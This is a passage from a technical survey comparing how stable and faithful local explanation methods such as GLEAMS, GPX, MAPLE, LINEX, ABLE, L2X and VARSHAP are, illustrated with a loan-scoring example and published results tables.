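Building the prior takes a lot of computation. The InterpretDL tutorial uses 2,000 ImageNet photographs with 3,000 copies each, which is six million queries. At the roughly 140 queries per second shown in its log, that would take about 12 hours. This step is only needed once per model, and the tutorial then uses 500 copies to explain a photograph.

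Li and colleagues report that G-LIME was more stable, consistent and accurate than LIME on real-world tasks. They aim to fix inconsistency between repeated runs of LIME, so "stable" here probably means repeatable. The tutorial runs both methods five times on one photograph of a fish, and G-LIME's highlighted patches vary visibly less between runs. However, it gives no scores and doesn't compare different photographs. The library also implements only a ridge version of the prior, without the elastic net or the LARS ranking, so users who try it are not testing the full method.

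### GLEAMS: one surrogate for the whole input space

*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) builds a single surrogate that covers all possible inputs and reads every local explanation from it. Two applicants' explanations therefore can't differ because their surrogates were fitted separately.

GLEAMS first spreads points over the ranges of the features with a Sobol sequence, which fills the space more evenly than random draws, and queries the model at each point. It then fits a linear model to all the points. If the fit is poor, it splits the space into two cells along one feature and fits a linear model in each. It keeps splitting each cell until the linear model there has an $R^2$ above 0.95 or too few points are left. To explain the prediction for an applicant, it finds the cell the applicant falls in and returns the coefficients of that cell's linear model, without querying the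 original model again.

*MeLIME* (2020) describes two older methods with a similar design. K-LIME divides the dataset by clustering and fits a linear model to each cluster, while LIME-SUP divides it with a supervised tree.

GLEAMS gives every input in a cell the same coefficients, so explanations within a cell are perfectly stable. Repeating an explanation also gives the same result, as long as the surrogate stays the same. But GLEAMS fits each cell separately, without requiring the coefficients of neighbouring cells to agree at their border.

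Suppose a loan score is the square of income, with income between 0 and 1, and GLEAMS always splits a cell in the middle. A single line has an $R^2$ of 0.94, so GLEAMS splits at 0.50. The line for the upper half fits well and has a slope of 1.50. GLEAMS splits the lower half again because its line doesn't fit well enough, and the cell from 0.25 to 0.50 gets a slope of 0.75. An applicant with an income of 0.499 therefore gets an attribution of 0.75 and one with 0.501 gets 1.50, although the model's slope is about 1.00 for both. The Lipschitz ratio for this pair is 375, compared with 2 for the model's true slope, and resampling in the same cells would not lower it.

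How bad this looks depends on the score. If neighbours' incomes are 0.01 apart and spread evenly, only about 1% of pairs fall on opposite sides of a given border, so the median ratio would be zero and the maximum enormous. But the borders in GLEAMS are known, so an implementation could warn an applicant who is close to one, or show the coefficients from both sides.

Visani and colleagues' main experiments measured neither stability nor repeatability. They tested whether features with larger attributions had a larger effect on the predictions, using a rank correlation. These are the results within GLEAMS's own cells for a neural network:

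| Dataset | GLEAMS | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| House prices | −0.19 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Parkinson's monitoring | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

On house prices, GLEAMS gave identical coefficients to every input in a cell, but the order of those coefficients was slightly worse than random. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features and suggest using more points. The paper gives the number of points as 15, presumably meaning $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Halving the range of each of ten features would divide these points among 1,024 cells, leaving only 32 points in each cell to fit 11 coefficients.

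GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous, which excludes many of the fields in a typical loan application. Its points are spread evenly over all combinations of feature values, so many of them describe applicants who could not exist.

### Explanations from one implicit decision tree

A surrogate that is accurate everywhere may be too large to build. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) uses a decision tree as the surrogate and computes only the part that concerns the current input. A tree with 30 questions on every path has about a billion leaves, but explaining one applicant requires only the 30 questions on that applicant's path.

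The explanation is a set of features that nearly determines the prediction. For example, if 99% of random applicants in this person's income and debt bands get the same decision as this person, income and debt form an explanation with an error of 1%. To find such a set, the algorithm adds one feature at a time. With the values of the features already chosen held fixed, it picks the feature that does most to keep the prediction stable under random changes to the input. Blanc and colleagues prove limits on the set's size and error for most inputs. Their proof covers binary features and inputs drawn uniformly at random.

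All explanations come from the same tree, which nobody sees in full. If two applicants differ only in a feature that isn't on the first applicant's path, they get identical explanations. If their paths separate, both explanations still contain every feature up to and including the one that separated them. With five different features on each path, two applicants who separate at the fourth question have an overlap of at least 4/6, or 0.67. If they separate at the first question, the minimum is 1/9, or 0.11.

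This guarantees that explanations are consistent with one tree, but not that they are stable. Two people who differ only in the feature at the top of the tree may get almost entirely different explanations. Blanc and colleagues suggest measuring the similarity of two inputs by where their paths through the tree separate. That measure is unsuitable for choosing neighbours in a stability test, because it selects pairs whose explanations are bound to overlap.

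### GPX: similar weights for similar inputs

Gaussian processes can remove the borders. Yoshikawa and Iwata (2020), in *Gaussian Process Regression with Local Explanation*, introduce GPX, a model that predicts with a different linear formula for each input:

$$y = w(x)^\top z + \text{noise}.$$

Here $z$ is a readable version of the input $x$, such as the words in a sentence, and $w(x)$ holds the weights that serve as the explanation. Letting every input have its own weights would leave far too many unknowns. GPX therefore assumes that each weight varies over the inputs as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at different inputs are correlated. The covariance between the weights at $x$ and $x'$ is

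$$k(x,x') = \theta_1 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{\theta_2}\right).$$

With $\theta_2 = 1$, the correlation is 0.99 for inputs 0.1 apart, 0.37 for inputs 1 apart and 0.02 for inputs 2 apart. So an applicant's weights depend mostly on similar applicants, instead of moving towards one average for the whole dataset. Where there are no similar training cases, the weights move towards zero. GPX learns the two constants from the data and also gives each weight an error bar.

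Yoshikawa and Iwata did measure stability across similar inputs. They computed the finite-sample Lipschitz ratio of the weights for each test case, with other test cases as neighbours, and averaged it over the test set. LIME and KernelSHAP explained an ordinary Gaussian process regression. The network lasso is another model with separate weights for each input, and it penalises differences between neighbours in a graph. Lower scores are better:

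| Dataset | GPX | LIME | KernelSHAP | Network lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.15 | 2.41 | 2.27 | 1.99 |
| Abalone | 3.09 | 11.81 | 11.63 | 15.77 |
| Diabetes | 1.16 | 1.87 | 1.40 | 2.69 |
| Boston | 1.45 | 4.18 | 2.18 | 3.47 |
| Fish | 1.50 | over 100,000 | 1.63 | 5.63 |
| Wine | 1.53 | over 1,000,000 | over 100,000 | 4.03 |
| Paper | 0.004 | 5.54 | 4.55 | 6.99 |
| Drug | 0.07 | 16.98 | 12.04 | 17.34 |

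GPX was the most stable on all eight datasets. Yoshikawa and Iwata suggest that LIME and KernelSHAP were less stable because they estimate the weights separately for each test case. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network lasso, like GPX, links neighbouring cases but was still less stable than LIME on four datasets and less stable than KernelSHAP on six.

The scores above 100,000 probably come from almost identical test cases, so they reveal little about typical neighbours.

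The comparison may also be unfair to KernelSHAP. GPX's weights are slopes, while a Shapley value includes the feature's value. In a linear model with a slope of 2, the slope is the same for every input, but the Shapley value changes by 2 for every unit of the feature. Unless Yoshikawa and Iwata converted the Shapley values into slopes, KernelSHAP would score worse than GPX even on a linear model.

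The results on the two text datasets, Paper and Drug, need particular caution. The test counts two inputs as similar if the distance between them, divided by the number of features, is below 0.05. This allows distances up to 0.5 with 10 features, but up to 25.6 with the 512 numbers that represent each sentence, and two unrelated sentences would typically be only about 32 apart. On the Paper dataset, GPX also predicted barely better than lasso, a linear regression with one set of weights for everyone (a mean squared error of 0.806 against 0.821). Its stability score of 0.004 suggests that it had learned nearly the same weights for every sentence. Lasso would have scored exactly zero, which is why the researchers left it out of the stability comparison.

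Unlike the other methods here, GPX makes the predictions as well as explaining them. It can't reproduce a sudden switch like the bank's three-year rule, but its explanations still describe the formula it uses. Smoothing can make its predictions less accurate, but the loss was small. On Digits, its error was 0.078, compared with 0.074 for ordinary Gaussian process regression, and on Boston both had an error of 0.116.

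Someone with an existing black-box model could train GPX on that model's outputs instead of the real outcomes. GPX would then be a surrogate for the whole input space, like GLEAMS but with gradual transitions. Its weights would be faithful only where it matched the model closely. Exact training takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training cases, so ten times as many cases take about a thousand times as long.

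## Stabilising explanations with nearby examples only

GPX makes an applicant's weights depend mostly on similar applicants, but it has to be fitted to the whole dataset. An explainer could instead fit a surrogate only to the applicant's real neighbours, or make better use of perturbed copies of the applicant, which requires no stored data. If these methods are as stable as those that use the whole dataset, stability doesn't require dataset-wide information.

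### Letting a forest or a network choose the neighbours

MAPLE fits a linear surrogate to real training examples and uses a random forest to decide how much each one counts. Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar (2018), in *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*, train the forest on the black-box model's outputs. When MAPLE explains an input $x$, training example $x_i$ counts with the weight

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,:\,\ell_t(x_i)=\ell_t(x)} \frac{1}{m_t},$$

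where $T$ is the number of trees, $\ell_t(x)$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $t$, and $m_t$ is the number of training examples in that leaf. The sum covers only the trees in which the two inputs share a leaf. Suppose a forest has two trees, and an applicant's leaves contain 4 and 10 training examples. An example in both leaves gets a weight of 0.175, and one that is only in the larger leaf gets 0.05.

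Two applicants who share a leaf in every tree get exactly the same explanation. If they share a leaf in 95 of 100 trees, 95% of the weight is identical. The weights therefore usually change in many small steps, whereas GLEAMS has a few large jumps at its borders. At a sharp threshold in the model, however, most trees split at about the same place, so the neighbours change all at once. Plumb and colleagues show this with a step function and use it as a warning sign. If an input's most influential examples lie mostly to one side of that input, the model's output probably jumps nearby.

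The MAPLE experiments tested faithfulness but not stability. They compared the surrogate's predictions with those of the model, a support vector regression, after slightly changing each test input in eight datasets. MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on seven datasets, and LIME's lead on the eighth was not significant. With larger changes to the inputs, LIME had a significantly lower error on the three datasets with the most features.

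The stability scores come from Dhurandhar and colleagues, who used MAPLE as a baseline. On Iris, as described earlier, MAPLE had no clear advantage over LIME. On MEPS, a survey used to predict how often people use healthcare, MAPLE's surrogates were closer to the model's predictions than LIME's (an average error of 0.063 against 0.158), but its coefficient inconsistency was higher (0.007 against 0.005).

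Correlated features may explain why real neighbours didn't help. LIME usually perturbs features independently, while features in real examples vary together. If two features have a correlation of 0.95, their coefficients have about ten times the variance they would have if the features were uncorrelated. Each MAPLE surrogate on Iris also used only ten flowers. MAPLE's sign agreement of 0.458 is about what random signs would give (0.5 for three explanations and 0.375 for four).

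*RL-LIM* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019), later renamed LIMIS, replaces the forest with a neural network. The network takes the input being explained, a training example and the model's prediction for that example, and outputs the probability of including the example in the fit. Training rewards selections whose surrogate matches the model at the input being explained and penalises large selections. The network learns from the whole dataset, so only the final fit is local.

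One of their synthetic tests resembles the bank's three-year rule. The output is $X_1 + 2X_2$ when $X_{10}$ is negative and $X_3 + 2X_4$ otherwise. LIME's coefficients were more than 1.6 away from the correct ones, even for inputs far from the switch at $X_{10} = 0$. A single linear model for all inputs would have coefficients of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, which are about 1.58 away if the distance is Euclidean. LIME therefore did no better than an explainer that ignores the switch, while RL-LIM's coefficients were much closer to the correct ones.

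RL-LIM's reward has a weakness that Plumb and colleagues had already identified in the usual test of faithfulness. A surrogate with all its coefficients at zero and an intercept equal to the model's prediction matches the model perfectly at the input but explains nothing. RL-LIM could get close to such a surrogate by selecting examples with nearly the same prediction as the input. The results show that it didn't do so on synthetic data, but it might have on real data, where Yoon and colleagues measured only agreement with the model and with the true outcomes at each test input. They did not test stability.

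### Clusters and borrowed patients

DLIME (Zafar and Khan, 2019) divides the training data into clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups. It assigns a new patient to the cluster of the nearest training patient and fits a linear regression to that cluster to explain the prediction. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times on one test patient from each of three medical datasets. DLIME selected the same features every time, while LIME's feature lists differed by 9% to 58% on average, measured as one minus their overlap.

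Any explainer without random draws would match DLIME's result. All three datasets had two clusters, so if the regression weights every cluster member equally, DLIME can produce only two explanations for each model. The published algorithm also computes each member's distance from the patient, which could serve as a weight and add some variation. As with GLEAMS, two similar patients on either side of a cluster border could get very different explanations.

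Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets may produce poor clusters. Their hepatitis data had 80 usable records, 64 of them for training, so the smaller cluster had at most 32 patients from which to estimate about 20 coefficients.

*ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) explains models trained on small datasets by borrowing examples from a larger one. For example, it explains a model trained on 763 patients from the Virgin Islands with the help of 96,738 patients from the US mainland. The method sorts the mainland patients into 15 clusters, each centred on a real patient. To explain a prediction for a Virgin Islands patient, it looks at the clusters whose central patient has the same label and takes the one whose central patient is most similar. It then adds the nearest neighbours of the patient being explained from the Virgin Islands data. A small network learns a representation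 of this combined group, and distances in that representation determine how much each example counts when fitting a linear surrogate.

Raza and colleagues report a Jaccard score (top-K overlap) of 100% for ITL-LIME in every setting. LIME scored 79% for a neural network on the Virgin Islands data. These scores compare the top three features over five runs on the same input, so they measure repeatability. DLIME also scored 100% in all eight settings without borrowing any data, and BayLIME scored 100% in six.

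They also changed the inputs and computed the local Lipschitz ratio, which does test stability between inputs. These are the results for neural networks, where lower is better:

| Target data | LIME | BayLIME | DLIME | ITL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, Virgin Islands | 1.065 | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.789 |
| Patients, Guam | 1.188 | 0.932 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| Students, eastern India | 1.011 | 0.816 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
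| Students, southern India | 0.989 | 0.805 | 0.800 | 0.753 |

ITL-LIME had the lowest ratio each time, but DLIME, using only the small dataset, achieved 52% to 80% of ITL-LIME's improvement over LIME. BayLIME, which uses a prior, did about as well as DLIME. This is a rare direct comparison of a prior with nearby examples, though the description of the baselines doesn't specify which prior BayLIME used.

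In the test, Raza and colleagues added slight noise to continuous features but drew new values at random for categorical ones, so some "neighbours" may have been quite different people. They also tried ITL-LIME without the borrowed data, but reported only faithfulness for that version. For the network on the Guam data, the F1 score for agreement with the model fell from 0.66 to 0.59. The borrowed patients may also have improved stability, but so may the learned weights, which DLIME doesn't have.

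### LINEX: several neighbourhoods share one surrogate

The basic version of LINEX, proposed by Dhurandhar and colleagues, needs no stored data. It makes perturbed copies of the input, as LIME does, then resamples them with replacement to form several neighbourhoods. The method draws on invariant risk minimisation, a way of training models to rely on patterns that hold under different conditions.

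The surrogate's coefficients are a sum $w = w_1 + \dots + w_k$, and each neighbourhood controls one part of it. With the other parts held fixed at their sum $w_{-i}$, LINEX chooses $w_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_{z \in \text{neighbourhood } i} \big(f(z) - (w_{-i} + w_i)^\top z\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w_{-i} + w_i\|_1 \le t, \;\; \|w_i\|_\infty \le \gamma.$$

The first limit keeps the whole surrogate sparse, as in Lasso. The second caps the absolute value of each coefficient within a part at $\gamma$. LINEX updates the parts in turn until they stop changing. In game theory, this stopping point is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own move.

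Suppose income is the only feature and there are two neighbourhoods. Fitting them separately gives a slope of 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Dhurandhar and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the largest coefficient from the separate fits, which is 0.6 here. Both parts start at zero.

1. The first part moves to 0.6, so the total is 0.6.
2. The best total for the second neighbourhood is 0.2, so the second part moves to −0.4.
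3. To bring the total back to 0.6, the first part would have to rise to 1.0, but the limit keeps it at 0.6. Nothing changes, and income gets an attribution of 0.2.

If the second slope is −0.2 instead, the second part would have to move to −0.8 in step 2, but the limit stops it at −0.6. The total is then zero and stays there, because the first part is already at its limit. Averaging the separate slopes would have given 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

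Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two neighbourhoods, LINEX returns whichever of the separate coefficients is closer to zero if they have the same sign, and zero if their signs differ. The proof assumes that the perturbed features are independent and the first limit is loose.

With an odd number of neighbourhoods, it returns the median slope, so slopes of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.2 even though they disagree. With an even number greater than two, the two-neighbourhood rule applies to the middle two slopes.

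According to the paper, LINEX tends to eliminate features when the model's gradient abruptly changes sign near the input. For example, a loan score might rise with the amount requested up to a peak and then fall. Near the peak the average slope is close to zero, so the coefficients from two resampled fits can easily differ in sign. But they can also differ in sign when a feature has a weak effect in a constant direction. Both neighbourhoods are resamples of the same copies, so opposite signs show only that the coefficient is uncertain.

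LINEX's rule also reduces noise less than averaging does when a feature is clearly important. If the two estimates were independent and normally distributed, the smaller one would have 68% of the variance of a single estimate, compared with 50% for their average. For a feature with no effect, LINEX's result would have 18% of the variance of a single estimate. Any advantage over averaging should therefore come mainly from weak features.

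The main experiments compared LINEX with LIME and with an average of LIME's explanations over the same two neighbourhoods. Infidelity is the average gap between the surrogate and the model at the input:

| Dataset | Measure | LIME | Averaged LIME | LINEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Coefficient inconsistency (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| | Unidirectionality (higher is better) | 0.646 | 0.704 | 0.802 |
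| | Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| MEPS | Coefficient inconsistency | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| | Unidirectionality | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.979 |
| | Infidelity | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.130 |

On Iris, LINEX cut coefficient inconsistency to about a seventh of LIME's, but averaging alone achieved 64% of that reduction. Each neighbourhood had only ten copies of a flower, so much of LIME's inconsistency was probably sampling noise, which more copies would also have reduced. LINEX's bias toward values near zero also lowers the inconsistency score, because the score falls when all attributions shrink.

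On MEPS, LINEX did not beat LIME on unidirectionality, the sign-agreement score. These scores are hard to interpret. The explanations keep five of 32 features, and the formula counts a zero as neither positive nor negative, so no explainer could score above 5/32, or 0.16. The published values near 0.98 suggest that the calculation counted shared zeros as agreement. If so, dropping features can raise the score.

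LINEX can also use more realistic neighbours, with mixed results. With MAPLE's neighbours on MEPS, it had the same coefficient inconsistency as MAPLE but higher infidelity (0.098 against 0.063). On small pictures of clothing, it had lower coefficient inconsistency than MeLIME (0.002 against 0.007) but higher infidelity (0.100 against 0.001). Across all datasets and measures, Dhurandhar and colleagues count LINEX as better than the baselines in 21 of 40 comparisons and worse in five.

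They also tried LINEX on a financial institution's fraud detector. Experts found its attributions sensible, especially their signs, for 913 of 1,000 invoices. The paper gives no such count for LIME. Experts can judge whether an attribution fits what they know about fraud, but the detector may have used the feature differently.

### ABLE: pairs of points across the decision boundary

ABLE, from November 2025, also uses no stored data. It makes 150 slightly noisy copies of the input. From each copy, it searches for a small change that flips the model's predicted class, then another that flips it back. This gives a pair of points on opposite sides of the decision boundary, both close to it. ABLE then fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and uses it as the explanation.

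These coefficients describe what separates approval from refusal near an applicant, while LIME's describe how the model's output varies around the applicant. If similar applicants lead to the same stretch of the boundary, they should get similar explanations. But an applicant may be about as close to refusal through higher debt as through lower income. A small change in the applicant's details can then change which stretch of the boundary is nearer for many of the copies.

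*ABLE* measures stability as the overlap between the top five features for an input and for one noisy copy of it. The tests covered six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network, with 100 inputs per dataset and ten random seeds. ABLE ranked first in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network, including four ties.

That count uses the best of four ABLE variants in each setting, but a user would have to choose one in advance. ABLE_FGSM, the variant with the highest average, scored higher than GLIME (the modified LIME by Tan and colleagues) in six settings and lower in eleven. Its lead in the published averages (0.932 against 0.903) depends on one network for classifying forest cover, where it scored 1.000 and GLIME scored 0.273. Without that network, the individual scores of both methods average about 0.94.

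Two of the four ties are on a dataset with only six features. Any two lists of five of those features share at least four, so the overlap can't fall below 0.67.

Three of the variants, including ABLE_FGSM, also need the model's gradients. The one that works with a black-box model averaged 0.901, almost the same as GLIME, but took two to four seconds per explanation instead of about 0.2. It scored higher on faithfulness, with an $R^2$ of 0.831 against 0.502. But the researchers tested each method on its own kind of neighbourhood, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each neighbourhood was to fit.

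### Data, queries and distance

| Method | Stored data | Model queries | What counts as near |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Training set | One per training example, reusable | Shared leaves in a forest |
| RL-LIM | Training set and some held-out examples | One per example, reusable | A trained network's choice |
| DLIME | Training set | One per training example, reusable | Distance between feature values |
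| ITL-LIME | A small dataset and a larger related one | One per example used, reusable | Distance, partly in a learned representation |
| LINEX (basic version) | None | As many as LIME | A kernel width, as in LIME |
| ABLE | None | At least 300 per explanation | A radius and the size of the change that flips the class |

The methods with stored data suit models with a fee for each query, because a saved prediction can be reused for many explanations. But these methods can take time to prepare. Training RL-LIM took almost five hours on a dataset of about 600,000 Facebook posts, after which each explanation took under ten seconds, compared with about 30 for LIME. LINEX needs no preparation but takes about 2.5 times as long as LIME to run.

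MAPLE is the least sensitive to units, because a tree splits the data in the same way whether income is recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars. In DLIME, the same change can alter which cluster a data point belongs to. ITL-LIME also requires two datasets with the same features and labels, and such pairs may be hard to find outside fields with standard records.

None of these papers compares its method with a trained explainer such as L2E or AIM. The results on Iris show that an explainer can become more stable without information from other inputs, but not whether it would be as stable as one trained on the whole dataset. A fair test would also include LIME averaged over many runs, since averaging accounted for most of LINEX's gain on Iris.

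## Checking that stability was not bought with wrong explanations

If a bank gave every applicant the average of the explanations for its whole dataset, the Lipschitz ratio and coefficient inconsistency would be zero, and top-K overlap and sign agreement would be 1. (On text, the overlap would be lower because an explainer can only list words that a document contains.) But the average explanation could be wrong for some applicants. Under the bank's three-year rule, only income counts for applicants with less than three years in their job, and only debt counts for everyone else. If the two effects are equally strong and 80% of applicants are in the second group, the average explanation ranks debt first for everyone, including the 20% whose debt doesn't affect the decision.

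A stability score therefore means little without a faithfulness score for the same explanations. One option is the infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x) = \mathbb E_I\Big[\big(I^\top e(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input. If lowering income by 0.1 lowers the model's score by 0.20, an explanation with an income slope of 2 predicts this exactly. An average explanation with a slope of 0.5 predicts a fall of 0.05, and adds 0.0225 to the infidelity.

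Stability and faithfulness don't always conflict. When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to integrated gradients on MNIST, max-sensitivity fell from 0.77 to 0.22 and infidelity from 2.75 to 1.52. They write that smoothing improved both measures for every explainer and dataset, although the sensitivity of gradient explanations on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15. Their theorem suggests expecting both to improve only if the original explanation varies much more than the model does and its errors at nearby points partly cancel. Random errors tend to cancel, but more averaging won't improve an explanation that is right for the neighbours and wrong for this input.

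### Rare inputs explained as typical ones

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) show such a case in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*. Their Smoothed SHAP replaces a person's Shapley values with a weighted average of the values for similar people. As the neighbourhood grows, this average becomes the average explanation for the whole dataset.

One example is a 42-year-old whom a model gave only a 9% probability of a high income, although the person had one. Before smoothing, the person's Shapley values were positive for age and negative for education. With a smoothing width above 1, both signs reversed, because the values for similar people had the opposite signs. Someone who saw only these smoothed values would get the wrong sign for both features. The paper recommends looking at the results for several widths together.

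A global prior or a trained explainer can make the same mistake, and an average faithfulness score may not reveal it. If the error is 0.05 for 95% of applicants and 0.40 for the other 5%, the average is 0.0675, which looks slightly better than an error of 0.07 for everyone.

The tester should compute faithfulness separately for subgroups, such as demographic groups or inputs that are unusually far from their tenth-nearest neighbour. Rare inputs may be harder for any explainer, so the tester should compare each result with that of a per-instance explainer on the same subgroup. A random sample of 500 test inputs contains only about 25 from a group that makes up 5% of the data, so the tester may need to add more inputs from that group.

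### Predictions hidden in the choice of features

Explainers that train a selector and an approximator together, as L2X does, can fail more strangely. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on MNIST digits and let it select one pixel per image. The approximator identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy.

The brightness of one pixel can't contain that much information. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can identify the digit and then choose a pixel whose position stands for that digit. The approximator learns which positions stand for which digits. Such a code needs only ten of the 784 positions, one for each digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective itself favours such a code when the input fully determines the class, there are no more classes than features, and the objective penalises longer lists.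 Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature.

These explanations can be very stable. If the selector uses the same position for every image of a 3, the explanations for any two of those images have an overlap of 1. Many stability tests only compare neighbours with the same predicted class, so this explainer would get a perfect score on them.

A selector can also leave out a feature that decides which other features matter. Under the bank's three-year rule, the selector could pick only income or only debt, whichever counts for the applicant. The approximator could then infer which rule applies from which feature it received. The explanations would never include years in the job, although that feature determines which rule the model applies to every applicant.

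Jethani and colleagues test for encoding with EVAL-X, a separate evaluator network that learns to predict the class $y$ from randomly masked inputs:

$$\max_\eta\ \mathbb E_{x,y}\,\mathbb E_{r}\big[\log q_\eta(y \mid m(x,r))\big].$$

The mask $r$ keeps each feature with probability one half, regardless of the input, and $m(x,r)$ is the masked input. Because the masks do not depend on the class, the evaluator cannot learn to infer the class from which features were kept. The tester then gives the evaluator the features that the explainer selected. When the explanations are for an existing black-box model, $y$ should be the model's prediction rather than the true label.

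Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the explainer's own approximator on random masks too. The selector then has to choose features whose values are informative, because the approximator can't adapt to its choices. BASE-X is a control that uses the same optimisation but trains both parts together, and INVASE is an older jointly trained explainer. The results on MNIST were:

| Explainer | Accuracy with its own approximator | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
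|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |

L2X's explanations were hardly better than guessing among ten digits. Comparing REAL-X with BASE-X is the most informative, since they differ mainly in joint training. INVASE seems to have failed instead because it selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which is close to giving every digit the average explanation.

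EVAL-X is weaker at detecting an omitted switch such as years in the job. On one synthetic dataset with a known switch feature, REAL-X selected that feature every time and L2X selected it 24.3% of the time, but their accuracies under EVAL-X were nearly equal, at 68.6% and 68.4%. A tester who suspects this problem should build a model with a known switch and check whether the explainer lists it.

A good EVAL-X score doesn't prove that an explanation describes the model either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations from words statistically associated with the predicted label, using no other information from the model. On film reviews, ten such tokens gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, too high for the test to flag them. This matters for AIM because its stability scores may partly reflect shared class vocabulary. Evaluators therefore still need to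 remove the listed words and query the black-box model itself.

Training a new classifier on the selected features doesn't solve the problem, because that classifier can learn the code too. According to *Don't be fooled* (2023), one warning sign is that a few selected features predict the label better than the full set does. The paper found this in methods that use the true label to compute the explanation. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) offers a general definition of encoding based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes the label if the choice of features still helps predict the label once the features' values are known.

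A drawback of REAL-X is that its approximator must predict well from any subset of features, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) keeps joint training but changes how the explainer hides features. In the paper's example, a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If the explainer always hides temperature by setting it to zero, the approximator can learn that zero means a warm day, and the selector can then leave temperature out of every warm-day explanation. Hide&Seek instead replaces hidden values with random draws from the feature's own distribution, so a replaced temperature looks like a real one.

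This makes a code harder to learn, but one can still be learned because independent draws can produce unrealistic combinations when features are correlated. Ellinson and colleagues report no leakage in their experiments, including those with highly correlated features.

L2E isn't at risk of this kind of private code, because its training compares its output with a teacher's attributions. Methods that pull a local fit towards a prior aren't at risk either. But Jethani and colleagues warn that a network that outputs the coefficients of a linear surrogate, as AIM's explainer does, can encode the prediction in those coefficients. AIM's loss partly protects against this by testing the surrogate on masked copies, if the copies change the model's prediction often enough.

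### Distant data that changes an attribution

Global information can also enter an explanation through the reference values for missing features. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with three invented patient groups, A, B and C, of 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000 patients. In the first dataset, every patient's outcome is $Y = X_1 + 0.2X_2$. In the second, groups A and B stay the same, but group C follows a formula in which $X_2$ matters only in combination with $X_1$.

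The paper then explains the prediction for a patient at the centre of group A, where both features are zero and the model behaves identically in both datasets. SHAP gives both features positive attributions with the first dataset, but with the second, the attribution of $X_1$ rises and that of $X_2$ becomes negative. The same happens when the exact formulas replace the trained network, so training errors are not the cause. The attributions from LIME and from VARSHAP, the paper's own method, are more consistent.

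A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose all of group C is at $(-2,-2)$, and the formula changes to $Y = X_1$ for anyone whose $X_2$ is below −1. Before the change, the prediction is 0 for the patient in group A and −2.4 for a reference patient in group C. Relative to that reference patient, the Shapley values are 2 for $X_1$ and 0.4 for $X_2$. After the change they are 2 and 0, because moving $X_2$ from −2 to 0 no longer affects the output. Group C makes up 5,000 of the 11,000 reference patients, so the overall attribution of $X_2$ falls by 0.18, even though a small increase in $X_2$ would affect this patient's prediction just as it did before.

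SHAP is meant to work this way. Its attributions add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. In the simplified example, the average prediction rises by 0.18, so the attributions have to fall by 0.18 in total. The new attributions are a correct comparison with the new population. They are misleading only if the patient or a doctor reads them as advice about small changes, because a negative attribution for $X_2$ would then suggest changing it in the wrong direction.

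VARSHAP avoids the dependence on distant patients by measuring a different quantity. It adds noise around the patient and measures how much the output's variance falls when a feature's value is known. For a linear model with slope $w$, the size of the attribution is $w^2$ times the variance of the noise. Slopes of 0.2 and −0.2 therefore get the same attribution, so the patient can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the feature.

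Gajewski and colleagues also claim that VARSHAP is more robust than competing methods, but their own rankings are mixed. Among eight explainer settings, the three that used VARSHAP had the best average ranks on the local Lipschitz estimate and the worst on relative input stability. Scale may explain this difference, because smaller attributions lower a raw distance but not a percentage change. The VARSHAP setting with the least noise ranked best on max-sensitivity and worst on relative input stability. KernelSHAP with reference values from the data had the best average rank on three faithfulness metrics, but it came last on two versions labelled "black", which presumably replace features with zeros.

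Neighbourhood SHAP, from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, keeps Shapley values but gives nearby reference cases more weight:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, f(x_S, r_i)}{\sum_i d_i}, \qquad d_i = \exp\!\big(-D(x,r_i)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

Here $f(x_S, r_i)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ come from the input and the rest come from reference case $r_i$. $D$ measures distance on the features that $r_i$ supplies. A very large $\sigma$ gives ordinary SHAP. Changing $\sigma$ changes only the weights, so it requires no new queries.

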